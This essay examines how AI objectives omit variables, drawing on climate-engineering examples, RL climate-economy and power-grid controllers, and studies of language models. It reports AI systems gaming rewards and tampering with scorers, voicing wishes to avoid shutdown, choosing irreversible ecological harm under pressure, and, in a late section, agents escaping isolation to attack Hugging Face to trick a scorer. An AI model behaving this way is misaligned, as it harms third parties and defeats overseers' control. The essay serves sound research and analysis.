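In the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures, Stuart Russell gave an example in which people ask an AI to reverse the acidification of the oceans. They forbid toxic by-products and harm to fish, but they don't think to mention oxygen. The AI comes up with a catalyst that works quickly, and the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, killing people.

The quantities can be checked. The air holds about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen (a mole is a fixed number of molecules, about 6 × 10²³). The ocean has taken up roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ moles of the carbon that people have emitted. If the reaction needed one molecule of oxygen for each atom of carbon, the share of the oxygen used would be

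(1.5 × 10¹⁶) / (3.7 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 0.0004,

or 0.04 per cent. To use up a quarter of the oxygen, the reaction would need about 600 molecules for each atom of carbon.

It is also hard to see what the oxygen would react with. A catalyst speeds up a reaction but does not supply the ingredients, and carbon dioxide does not burn. Burning every living thing, all the organic matter in the soil and all the known fossil fuels would use no more than a few per cent of the oxygen in the air. Nitrogen is plentiful enough and can in principle combine with oxygen and water to form dilute nitric acid, but without a catalyst this reaction is far too slow to matter. A catalyst that sped it up would make the sea much more acidic, which the AI in the example is trying to avoid.

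If the atmosphere lost a quarter of its oxygen, breathing at sea level would become about as hard as it is now at 2,400 metres. Bogotá is higher than that, so the loss would not suffocate everyone. People who live at high altitude would be in serious danger, and so would many animals. Engines and fires would also burn less well.

The example needs several other assumptions. The AI has to prefer a reaction that wastes oxygen, although the task needs very little. The omitted-variable theorem applies only if taking more oxygen raises the AI's score, so leaving oxygen out of the objective is not enough. The catalyst also has to spread through the ocean before anyone can stop it. Laboratories already measure the yearly loss of a few parts per million of oxygen from the air due to fossil fuels, so they would notice a much faster fall. Finally, the AI must know enough chemistry to invent the catalyst,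 but either not know that people would object or not care.

Russell used the example to illustrate how easily people forget a variable, and it does that well even though the chemistry doesn't work. Someone who had listed toxins and fish could easily have missed oxygen. But the example is weak evidence that a climate goal could lead to a particular catastrophe.

A more ordinary plan would be to add lime, which is alkaline, to the sea. Cancelling the effect of the absorbed carbon would take about 430 billion tonnes of lime, roughly a thousand years of production at today's rate. Kilns make lime by heating limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide. Making this much lime would release about 340 billion tonnes of the gas, or about nine years of current fossil-fuel emissions, not counting emissions from the kilns' fuel. Some of the gas would dissolve in the sea and partly acidify it again, so an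 agent with an acidity goal would have some reason to capture it. But the objective would not penalise warming from the gas that stayed in the air. The lime could also make water near the ships spreading it alkaline enough to kill plankton.

### Learning agents in simulated climate economies

All these plans are ones that people thought of. Researchers have also let agents search for climate policies by themselves, in models that combine the climate with the economy. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, did this first with a model of just three quantities: the excess carbon in the air (A), yearly economic output (Y) and society's accumulated knowledge of renewable energy (S). They change according to

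dA/dt = E − A/τ_A

dY/dt = (β − θA)Y

dS/dt = R − S/τ_S

Here E is emissions, R is the renewable energy produced, β is the basic growth rate of 3 per cent a year, and θ sets how strongly carbon damages growth. The two τ terms make excess carbon and unused knowledge decline over time. More knowledge makes renewables cheaper, and they then replace fossil fuels.

Each year the agent could do nothing, halve the basic growth rate, make renewables cheaper through taxes and subsidies, or combine the two measures. It had to keep excess carbon below 345 billion tonnes and output above $40 trillion a year. If the agent did nothing, the model moved from its present state towards a stagnant fossil-fuel economy with 350 billion tonnes of excess carbon, just over the limit.

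Strnad and colleagues compared two rewards. The first gave one point for every step within the limits, and the second gave more points the further the world was from them. After enough training, agents with the second reward always reached a future with no excess carbon and unlimited growth. Agents with the first sometimes did the same, but sometimes reached a state where renewable knowledge had fallen to zero. There the economy ran on fossil fuels, close to both limits, and stayed within them only because the agent kept intervening. No sequence of the available policies led back to the safe region. The agent still received the maximum reward, because every step within the limits earned one point whether or not staying there required constant intervention.

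That is a real example of an omission with lasting consequences, but a fairly mild one because the economic floor still held. The agents also found routes to the safe region that an earlier mathematical method had classified as impossible. They first slowed growth while supporting renewables, then dropped the limit on growth at the right moment.

Strnad and colleagues' second model had seven quantities, including population. Its limits applied to carbon and to consumption per person, so population was an omitted variable, as in Russell's radio example. The agents could subsidise renewables, tax carbon and protect nature. The general strategy the researchers describe is to protect nature throughout, subsidise renewables most of the time and delay the carbon tax until people can afford it. At one stage of training, agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and broke the carbon limit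 more than a century into the run. With more training they learned to act early.

Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations*, put several agents into the three-quantity model. Each agent ran its own economy, but they all shared one atmosphere. When all of them were rewarded for staying far from the limits, they reached the good outcome in about 88 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on the number of agents and whether they started from the same position. Training six or eight agents took much longer than training one.

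The results were much worse when the agents had different goals. If one of two agents was rewarded only for economic output, the pair still reached the good outcome in some runs, because carbon eventually damages output. If one was rewarded for putting as much carbon as possible into the air, the other could not make up for it. An agent whose own economy suffered little climate damage also tended to pursue growth, even with the same reward as its partner.

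These experiments also produced a loophole. Agents collected points at every step until they reached the good outcome, which ended the run. In some runs with a carbon-maximising opponent, an agent with the supposedly safe reward could score higher by slowing its opponent down and never reaching the goal, even though it wasn't trying to harm the climate. Rudd-Jones and colleagues dealt with this by discounting, which means giving later points less weight than earlier ones.

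Neither team reported a catastrophic shortcut, such as a plan that met the carbon limit by starving people. This is only weak evidence that a more capable system would not find one, because the agents could choose only from a handful of conventional policies, which did not include fertilising an ocean, seizing farmland or releasing a catalyst. The designers also set a minimum level of output or consumption, which blocked the most obvious way to cut emissions at people's expense.

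Later models give agents more options. In RICE-N, which Rawat (2026) covers in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, each region of the world is a learning agent that decides how much to save and how far to cut emissions. Regions can also negotiate and trade, and they can use border tariffs to keep a group of countries committed to climate action. Research on such systems has continued with *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026).

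Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, list the choice of reward and the search for catastrophic outcomes among the field's unsolved problems. They suggest that recognising a dangerous path may be easier than proving that a recommended one is safe, and that a map of the dangerous paths would be useful in itself. They also warn that an agent's solution can only be as valid as the simulator used to find it. For example, if the simulator doesn't model oxygen, a plan that uses up the oxygen will look harmless.

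## Power grids: what a controller is rewarded for and what it can reach

AI is more likely to get control of an electricity grid than of the climate. Operators already run grids from control rooms around the clock, and researchers have built simulators where AI agents can learn to do the same job.

### What a grid has to do

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. Most large generators spin in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise the output of some power stations within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers, starting at 49 cycles a second in continental Europe. Without these cuts, the shortage could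 get worse as more generators disconnect to avoid damage.

Operators must also keep the voltage in a safe range and the flow on every line below its thermal limit, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of learned grid control. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and may touch the trees below it. Nobody can send power from a particular generator to a particular customer, because physical laws determine how the flow divides among the lines. When one line fails, its share moves to the others and may overload them too, so a local fault can become a large blackout.

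Grid operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, supply a town that uses 120 MW. Each carries 60 MW, well below its limit, but if one fails, the other must carry all 120 MW. Under the rule, the two lines together can carry only 100 MW.

A controller has several ways to relieve an overloaded line. It can switch lines on or off, or change how they connect inside a substation, which costs almost nothing. It can *redispatch* generators, meaning that some produce more and others less than planned, and it can *curtail* wind or solar farms, which wastes clean energy. Both usually require paying someone. Batteries can absorb power in one place and release it later. As a last resort, the controller can cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

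### What researchers reward

Since 2019 the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which agents manage a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The simulator balances supply and demand and controls the voltage by itself, so the agents mainly have to prevent overloads. Van der Sar and colleagues collected the reward functions of more than a dozen agents and found that most of the functions were variations on a few formulas.

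| Reward per step | What it counts | Reward if the grid fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all lines of 1 − (F/L)², or 0 for an overloaded line | Spare room on each line (F is the flow, L the limit) | 0 to −200, depending on the version |
| 2 − ρ, or 2 − 2ρ once ρ reaches 0.95 | ρ, the flow on the fullest line as a share of its limit | −10 or −300 |
| Demand ÷ generation − 0.9 | Energy lost on the way to customers | −1 |
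| 1 | Survival | 0 |
| 0.7 × share of generating capacity left idle, weighted by cost, + 0.3 × average spare room on lines | Cost and spare room | −20 |

The first formula gives an empty line a full point, a line at half its limit 0.75 points and a line at 90 per cent 0.19. With no demand, every line would be empty and every generator idle, so the first and last formulas would give their highest possible scores. Customers keep their supply because the simulator ends the run as soon as any of them loses it. None of the formulas includes carbon dioxide, river temperature or land.

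In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) used a reward based on the cost of lost energy. The price of electricity cancels out of their formula, leaving demand divided by generation. An agent that generates 1,000 MW to deliver 970 MW scores 0.97. Disconnecting a distant town could raise this ratio, because long lines lose more energy, but the researchers did not give their agents that option.

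### When it pays to crash the grid

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues also warn against a reward that is negative at most steps, because an agent may learn to crash the grid early to end the run and avoid further penalties. They describe this as a risk and do not report an agent that did it.

The condition is easy to work out. Suppose that an agent loses c points at every step and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ slightly below 1. Keeping the grid running forever costs

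c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

If c is 1 and γ is 0.99, the total is 100 points. A crash with a penalty of less than 100 points is then the better choice. The designer can prevent this by making the crash penalty at least as large as the worst possible total.

In *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) used a reward that needs this care. At each step, it subtracts the energy lost plus 100 times the amount by which voltages and flows go outside their limits. They trained their agents on a small grid with a wind farm, a solar plant, a battery and a car park full of electric vehicles. Henry and Ernst (2021) had introduced this grid in *Gym-ANM*. The reward for a step can't fall below −100, so with γ at 0.99, a crash penalty of 10,000 points would always be enough to stop a crash from scoring better than continuing.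 Cestero and colleagues obtained a controller that ran the grid well, so a reward made of penalties need not lead to a crash.

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues chose the other remedy, a reward between 0 and 1 at nearly every step. An agent that crashes the grid then loses the points it would have earned later, even if the crash itself carries no penalty. This is also why some formulas in the table can safely give 0 for a failed grid.

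In a real blackout, costs continue after the power fails. The agent has an incentive to crash the grid only because the simulator stops counting costs at that point. But an agent trained in such a simulator could behave the same way in a real control room, where its designers would see a controller that performed worst when the grid was under the most strain.

### How well learned controllers do

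*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a set of standard tests built with engineers from the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO (Britain) and 50Hertz (Germany). The simulated grids have 14, 36 or 118 substations, and an agent has to keep one running for a month. In 32 tasks it switches lines and rearranges substations, and in seven it adjusts generators and batteries. A single substation on the larger grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. The reward combines how long the grid keeps running, spare capacity on the lines and the cost of redispatching.

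Another 64 tasks add explicit safety constraints. In half of them, the constraint allows no unmet demand and no isolated parts of the grid. In the other half, violations accumulate whenever a line is overloaded or has tripped because of an overload, and the total must stay below a set limit.

On the smallest grid, the best agent kept the power on for 99 per cent of the month, with help from a simple rule to do nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its limit. Without the rule, the same algorithm managed 74 per cent. On the larger grids, no agent averaged even 30 per cent, or about nine days. Agents that could only adjust generators and batteries did worse, keeping the power on for 17 per cent of the month on the smallest grid.

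Marchesini and colleagues tested the safety constraints on the smallest grid, where the constrained agent failed to learn effective control and overloaded lines more severely than agents with no constraint. They suspect that the constrained problem was too hard for the algorithm. Designers who remember to add a missing variable to an objective therefore still can't be sure that the trained agent will respect it.

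These results come from standard algorithms with at most 48 hours of training, so they are weak evidence of what a much stronger system could do. Learning may not be the best approach to this problem. An agent based on the game-playing program AlphaZero won the 2022 competition, but the programs in second and third place searched through possible actions without any learning. All these agents failed by running the grid badly, and none was capable enough to harm something else by running it too well.

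### A dispatcher with 1,000 MW of demand

The simulators end a run when a customer loses power, but grid operators sometimes have to cut customers off, so a real dispatcher's objective must put a price on doing so. Economists call this the *value of lost load*. Estimates vary widely but are typically thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour or more.

Suppose that a dispatcher has to supply 1,000 MW for an hour. It has 300 MW of wind, 500 MW of gas and 300 MW of coal. Its designers tell it to minimise

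J = Σ (cᵢ + w eᵢ) gᵢ + V u,

where gᵢ is the output of each source, cᵢ its cost per megawatt-hour, eᵢ its emissions in tonnes per megawatt-hour and u the demand left unserved. The weight w puts a price on carbon dioxide, here $100 a tonne, and V is the price of unserved energy.

Wind costs nothing to run and emits nothing. Each megawatt-hour from gas costs $50 and emits 0.4 tonnes, so it adds 50 + 100 × 0.4 = $90 to the objective J. Coal costs $40 and emits 1 tonne, so it adds $140. The dispatcher uses a source only if each megawatt-hour from it adds less than V, because otherwise it can lower J by cutting off customers.

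| Price of unserved energy, V | Wind | Gas | Coal | Customers cut off | Emissions | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 300 MW | 0 | 0 | 700 MW | 0 t | $35,000 |
| $100 | 300 MW | 500 MW | 0 | 200 MW | 200 t | $65,000 |
| $150 | 300 MW | 500 MW | 200 MW | 0 | 400 t | $73,000 |
| $10,000 | 300 MW | 500 MW | 200 MW | 0 | 400 t | $73,000 |

The cuts stop once V exceeds $140, the full cost of the dirtiest plant that the dispatcher needs. At exactly $140, burning coal and cutting off the last 200 MW score the same. If the designers forget the term, V is zero, and blacking out everyone scores as well as any other plan.

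The threshold also depends on the weight given to carbon. If the designers raise w to $1,000 a tonne, coal adds $1,040 and the dispatcher cuts customers off if V is below that. With V at $10,000, w would have to pass $9,960 a tonne, far above any carbon price in use. But a dispatcher told only to minimise emissions in effect has an infinite w, so no finite V would keep it from cutting customers off.

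A strict rule against cutting anyone off avoids this problem until there is a real shortage. If the gas plant fails, only 600 MW remains and 400 MW of demand must go unserved, whatever the objective is. The dispatcher must then choose whom to cut off, and a single V gives it no reason to spare a hospital rather than a warehouse. A single V also treats losing 400 MW for one hour in spring as equal to losing 40 MW for ten hours in a winter storm, although people can die in the second case. Who loses power, when, and for how long are omitted variables too, and grid companies deal with them by keeping lists of critical customers and rotating the cuts.

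### What AI does in grids in late 2026

Most of the AI that electricity companies use makes forecasts or recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of the state's demand, listed only two current uses of machine learning: forecasting the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and detecting anomalies in market prices. ERCOT hopes to use machine learning for much more, including automation, but most of the systems it describes would advise operators. It also says that power engineers hesitate to trust a model whose reasoning they can't follow.

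AI is also commonly used for planning. A company that wants to connect a power station or data centre must wait for a study of how the connection would affect the grid, and these studies have become a bottleneck. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy have used AI to speed up parts of the process. According to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026), ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for connection study tools, and for tools that manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

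Grids have long relied on automation that acts without human approval. Relays cut off customers when the frequency falls, following fixed rules that engineers can check in advance, and newer software bids batteries into power markets. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many learning systems act alone. Marchesini and colleagues note that people still rearrange substations by hand, relying on what has worked before. A manager at the chip company Nvidia told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that humans will remain in the loop for now. The same article mentions concerns that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are supposed to prevent.

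On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for it. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the known uses in the state include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and finding spare capacity for large customers. The commission's concerns include invented outputs, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness".

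There is little evidence on whether utilities can audit AI systems, and it is not reassuring. One expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. This caution limits the harm for now, because a system that only advises can't cut off anyone's power.

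Grid operators may themselves push to automate some of their decisions. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed a small sample of 15 operators in the Nordic countries. The answers suggested that balancing the grid takes more active work as supply becomes more volatile, and that automation is essential. The operators also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need.

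### From a bad dispatch decision to a depleted planet

A badly designed dispatcher could cause a long blackout, which would stop water pumps, hospital equipment and heating. But the dispatcher in the example can't use up the world's resources, because it controls only 1,100 MW of existing plant. Running all of it at full output for a year would emit about 4.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.01 per cent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions.

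To do damage on a planetary scale, a grid controller would first need the authority to build and buy, so that it could add power stations instead of only choosing among those it has. This is a large step, because today a utility's managers, its regulators and often a court have to agree before anyone builds a major plant.

It would also need a long horizon. The competition agents plan in five-minute steps. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, a point earned a day later counts for about 5 per cent of a point now, and a point earned a week later for about two billionths. A power station takes years to build, so such an agent would never find one worth building. A more patient planner that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would value a permanent gain of $1 million a year at $20 million today. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would value the same gain at $1 billion, so very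 small improvements can justify very large projects.

Even a planner with authority and patience will stop building if its objective has a natural stopping point. Suppose it has to meet demand at least cost, with V at $10,000 per MWh, and each new 100 MW plant costs $10 million a year. Shortages become rarer as capacity grows, so the first plant would prevent 3,000 MWh of blackouts a year, the second 1,200 MWh and the third only 200 MWh. Preventing those blackouts is worth $30 million, $12 million and $2 million a year, respectively. The planner builds two plants and stops, since the third would cost five times as much as it saved.

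Setting the same price V too low makes the dispatcher cut customers off, and setting it too high makes the planner build too much. The third plant becomes worthwhile above $50,000 per megawatt-hour, and with an infinite V the planner would keep building as long as there was any chance of a blackout.

Now suppose that the planner's goal is to maximise the *reserve margin*, which measures how far generating capacity exceeds peak demand:

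(capacity − peak demand) / peak demand.

A grid with 1,100 MW of capacity and 1,000 MW of demand has a reserve margin of 10 per cent. Each additional 100 MW of capacity raises the margin by 10 percentage points, no matter how much has already been built. The benefit never shrinks and the objective doesn't include the cost, so the planner has no reason to stop building while land and metal remain.

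The planner could also raise the margin by driving customers away. Halving demand to 500 MW would bring the margin to 120 per cent, the same as doubling capacity to 2,200 MW. If driving customers away were easier than building power stations, the planner would do that first. The same formula could therefore lead to overbuilding, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, or to driving customers away, which he calls perverse instantiation.

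An objective can also gain or lose its stopping point when the agent's powers change. The reward for spare room on power lines is at most one point per line, so the total is limited as long as the number of lines is fixed. If the agent could build lines, each empty one would add another point, and the highest-scoring grid would have as many useless lines as possible. Several of the competition agents used the average over all lines instead of the sum, which keeps the score below 1 however many lines there are. An agent could still raise the average by adding empty lines, but each would raise it less than the last, and even a small penalty for building would eventually outweigh the gain.

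A "least cost" goal is safer than a "maximum margin" goal, but only if the planner has to pay for what it uses. It would still have no reason to protect a river that supplies free cooling water, and it would have less reason to stop building if it could get land or metal by fraud. The planner would also have to build enough to meet demand, which could grow enormously if other machines became the main customers.

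No utility would knowingly tell a planner to maximise its reserve margin without limit, because customers would have to pay for the idle plants. But human-run utilities have faced a weaker form of the same incentive. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that a utility with a guaranteed return on its capital will tend to invest too much. Regulators respond by reviewing large projects and refusing to let utilities charge customers for wasteful ones.

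## Whether a capable system would respect limits nobody stated

If a grid planner drove its customers away to raise the reserve margin, any engineer would see that something had gone wrong, and a superintelligence presumably would too. This is an old objection to the whole scenario. If it is correct, the second premise is false, because the agent would supply the missing limit itself.

### The objection that it would know better

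Steven Pinker has argued that the disaster stories depend on a machine that is both brilliant and obtuse. To re-engineer the climate, an AI would have to understand chemistry, economics and people. Intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals. People who ask for less carbon dioxide obviously also want to stay alive. Even children can understand this, and it's hard to see how an AI that couldn't would outwit the world's engineers.

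In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) reports a similar exchange. Eliezer Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that is told to maximise human happiness, measures happiness by counting smiling faces, and fills the universe with tiny smileys. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard and others answered that reducing happiness to smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

The usual reply is that an agent can know what people want without acting on it. An agent with a fixed objective chooses the action a with the highest expected score,

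Σ P(o | a) S(o),

where P(o | a) is its estimate of the chance that a leads to outcome o, and S(o) is the score of that outcome. Learning more about people improves P, because the agent can better predict what they will do, enjoy or regret. It leaves S as it was. Suppose that one plan removes 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and ruins a fishery, while another removes 9 billion tonnes and harms nothing. If the score counts tonnes, the agent picks the first plan, even if it is certain that everyone would prefer the second.

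People similarly know that natural selection gave them sexual desire because it leads to children, yet they use contraception. Understanding the process that shaped them did not make them adopt its "goal". An agent with the wrong goal can even be more dangerous if it knows what people want, because it can predict who will object and when.

This reply assumes that S stays fixed while P improves. That holds for the aerosol optimisers and the grid dispatcher, because somebody wrote their formulas in advance. It may not hold for a system that takes instructions in words, because it has to interpret a request, using what it knows about people, before it has a goal to pursue. Better understanding would then improve the goal as well as the predictions, as Pinker expects.

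### Values learned from text

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, develops this into a newer objection. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in billions of documents. Most authors propose things that their readers would find acceptable, so harmful continuations are improbable. A language model asked to design a paperclip factory might consider new molecular techniques, but Heylighen argues that it would not suggest people as a raw material, even if the techniques allowed it. Each step of its plan has to be plausible by the standards of the texts it learned from, and it does not rank whole plans by a single number.

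Heylighen also argues that a strict maximiser could not work. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰ ways (about 4 × 10⁸⁸), which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has far more possibilities than chess, so any real intelligence needs values to judge what is relevant. An AI that ignored everything except paperclips could not become a threat because it would have too many options to evaluate.

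But an agent can do harm with any plan that works, even if it isn't the best one. Chess programs cannot examine 10⁸⁸ games either, yet they beat every human at a game with a single goal. They use rules of thumb about which positions look promising, and these need not include any human values.

The argument from text is stronger, but the paperclip factory is an easy case for it. Hardly anyone has written a serious plan for feeding people into machines, but people have written many plans for damming rivers, draining wetlands and clearing forests, often with approval. A system that had absorbed the values people actually live by might flood Stephen Hawking's anthill, just as his engineer does. *Bioalignment* (2026), by Trent Northen and Mingxun Wang, provides some evidence of a lean in this direction. It found that language models favour synthetic over biological solutions to problems in energy,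 materials, manufacturing and algorithms. That preference need not harm anything, but it suggests that training on text does not automatically produce a high regard for living systems.

Prediction is also only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on people's ratings and partly on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Heylighen thinks the ratings reinforce the values learned from text, but concedes that strong pressure to maximise one measure encourages *reward hacking*, in which a system earns the reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested this with four games that contained loopholes. One involved a proxy measure, and another let the model tamper with its reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

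*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes a different weakness in ratings. Rewards tend to mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means, even when a system learns the reward from people. For example, raters might favour energy plans with large reserves because reserves usually keep the lights on. A system trained on their ratings could pursue reserves even where they don't help keep the lights on.

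An early sign of such tendencies came from questionnaires. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 finding that language models' answers expressed desires to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and that these desires grew with model size and further fine-tuning. However, a model's statements about itself are a poor guide to its behavior, and later experiments gave models something to manage.

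### Shared fisheries and bounded targets

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), puts several language-model agents in charge of a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. As *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes it, the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each round, every agent privately chooses its catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 units. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds.

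Five agents that take 10 units each leave 50, which double to 100. They can do this for all 12 rounds and catch 600 units. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and they empty the lake in the third with a total catch of 160.

Few of the models in the original experiments sustained the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures came from an inability to reason about long-term consequences. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and better planning should fix this failure. The agents' goal was a large catch over the long run, so emptying the lake worked against their own goal. A climate planner that drained a river its goal did not depend on would not be making that mistake.

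In a later version of the simulation, five agents proposed rules for the fishery and voted on them, and the software enforced the result. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) found that this raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant. The advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five, which is not very surprising, because no rule about catches could then have saved everyone.

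In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks where more is worse beyond a certain point. Each model did ten runs of each task, with 100 steps per run. In one task, both models mostly kept a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. When there were two quantities, each with its own target, both models sometimes drove one of them far past its target.

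In one of these runs, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then kept adding to the second quantity, which finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another run the additions grew, reaching 325 units at step 99, and the quantity ended 10,978 units too high.

The model was not maximising its reward, although this looks like the behaviour of a maximiser. It earned one point for each unit it added and lost ten for each unit above the target. At step 99 it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000, and both figures were available to it. In a third task, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to divide 10 units a step between two goals with diminishing returns. In one run it allocated all 10 units to the first goal from step 11 onwards. By the last step it was earning less than one point for the harvest and losing 460 for the imbalance.

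Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including that the models copy their own recent actions or fall back on a habit of treating more as better. An explicit hint about balance helped but did not stop the failures. Their paper shows selected runs and gives no overall failure rate, but readers can calculate one from the raw data they published for all the runs. An AI that lost track of its task this badly would also be bad at engineering the climate. But the failures are still worrying because the instructions stated the limits and the models kept to them at first, so a good start on a long task does not guarantee that a limit will last.

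### Ecological decisions under pressure

*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tests the second premise more directly, on much newer models. Northen and Wang used AI to help write scenarios in which a manager must choose between options. In 22 of them, at least one option does irreversible harm for a short-term gain and at least one other benefits all sides. They gave the model each scenario at six levels of pressure. The wording is neutral at first, and later levels include a single metric as the only objective, a threat to decommission the model or an instruction to ignore side effects.

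The table shows how often Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B chose the irreversible harm. The last column gives the results for a copy that Northen and Wang trained further on texts about outcomes that are good for people, the biosphere and AI, including adapted World Bank project evaluations.

| Pressure | Answering at once | Answering in free text | Answering at once, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
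| Neutral | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Performance target | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| One metric is the only objective | 9% | 27% | 0% |
| Threat of decommissioning | 14% | 41% | 0% |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 64% | 68% | 0% |
| Maximal | 77% | 91% | 5% |

The third row is the closest to the climate and grid scenarios. Only the metric was supposed to matter, but the original model avoided the irreversible harm in 20 of 22 cases when it answered immediately, and in 16 of 22 when it could write a short explanation. It usually supplied the missing limit, as Heylighen would predict. Its behaviour changed most when the instructions told it to ignore side effects, but the operator had then waived the limit, so that result is better evidence of the model's obedience than of its understanding. The figures for answers with explanations are less reliable, because the length limit cut off about half of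 those answers and the researchers then had to force a choice.

Northen and Wang also tested 21 models that developers can access over the internet. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, is its average rate of harmful choices across the six levels, with the first and last counting half. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.927. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0, and the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232. Most of the others expressed concern for living things in their responses but made harmful choices under pressure.

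An operator can also remove the restraint with a few sentences. When Northen and Wang told the original Qwen model to use warm language about sustainability but base its decisions on near-term business figures, it chose irreversible harm in 91 per cent of cases, with no other pressure. The trained copy in the last column of the table resisted much better. Oddly, two heavier versions of the same training gave less protection than the light one.

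These scores warrant some caution. The researchers tested each model once, and changing only a software library lowered Qwen's score from 0.250 to 0.196. Claude models helped write the scenarios, which could favour other Claude models. The test also lists the options, so a model only has to reject the harmful one, whereas a climate planner would have to notice the harm among the consequences of its own plan.

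### Agents that go beyond their task

An agent that suspects an unstated limit could ask about it. In tests by Scale AI, coding agents rarely did, even when they had built-in tools for asking people questions. This was partly because the surrounding software sometimes discouraged questions once work had begun, which should be fairly easy to change.

Some agents have crossed limits that they clearly understood. The largest known case began in July 2026, when the AI company OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into practice programs. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate managed to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems,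 investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have aimed mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, without checking the results in detail. It found that 97 sought the scorer or information about it, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials (an agent could have several motives). These are instrumental goals, since the access was useful only for passing the test.

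This is a problem for the argument from text. The agents were language models trained on human writing about honesty and trespass, and they could tell that the attack was out of bounds, but that did not stop most of those on the message board. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

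The agents did not behave exactly like maximisers of their own scores. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn more about the scorer, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The setting was unusual because breaking into software was the skill being tested. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the message board were a minority, though nobody knows what the rest would have done if they had found the board.

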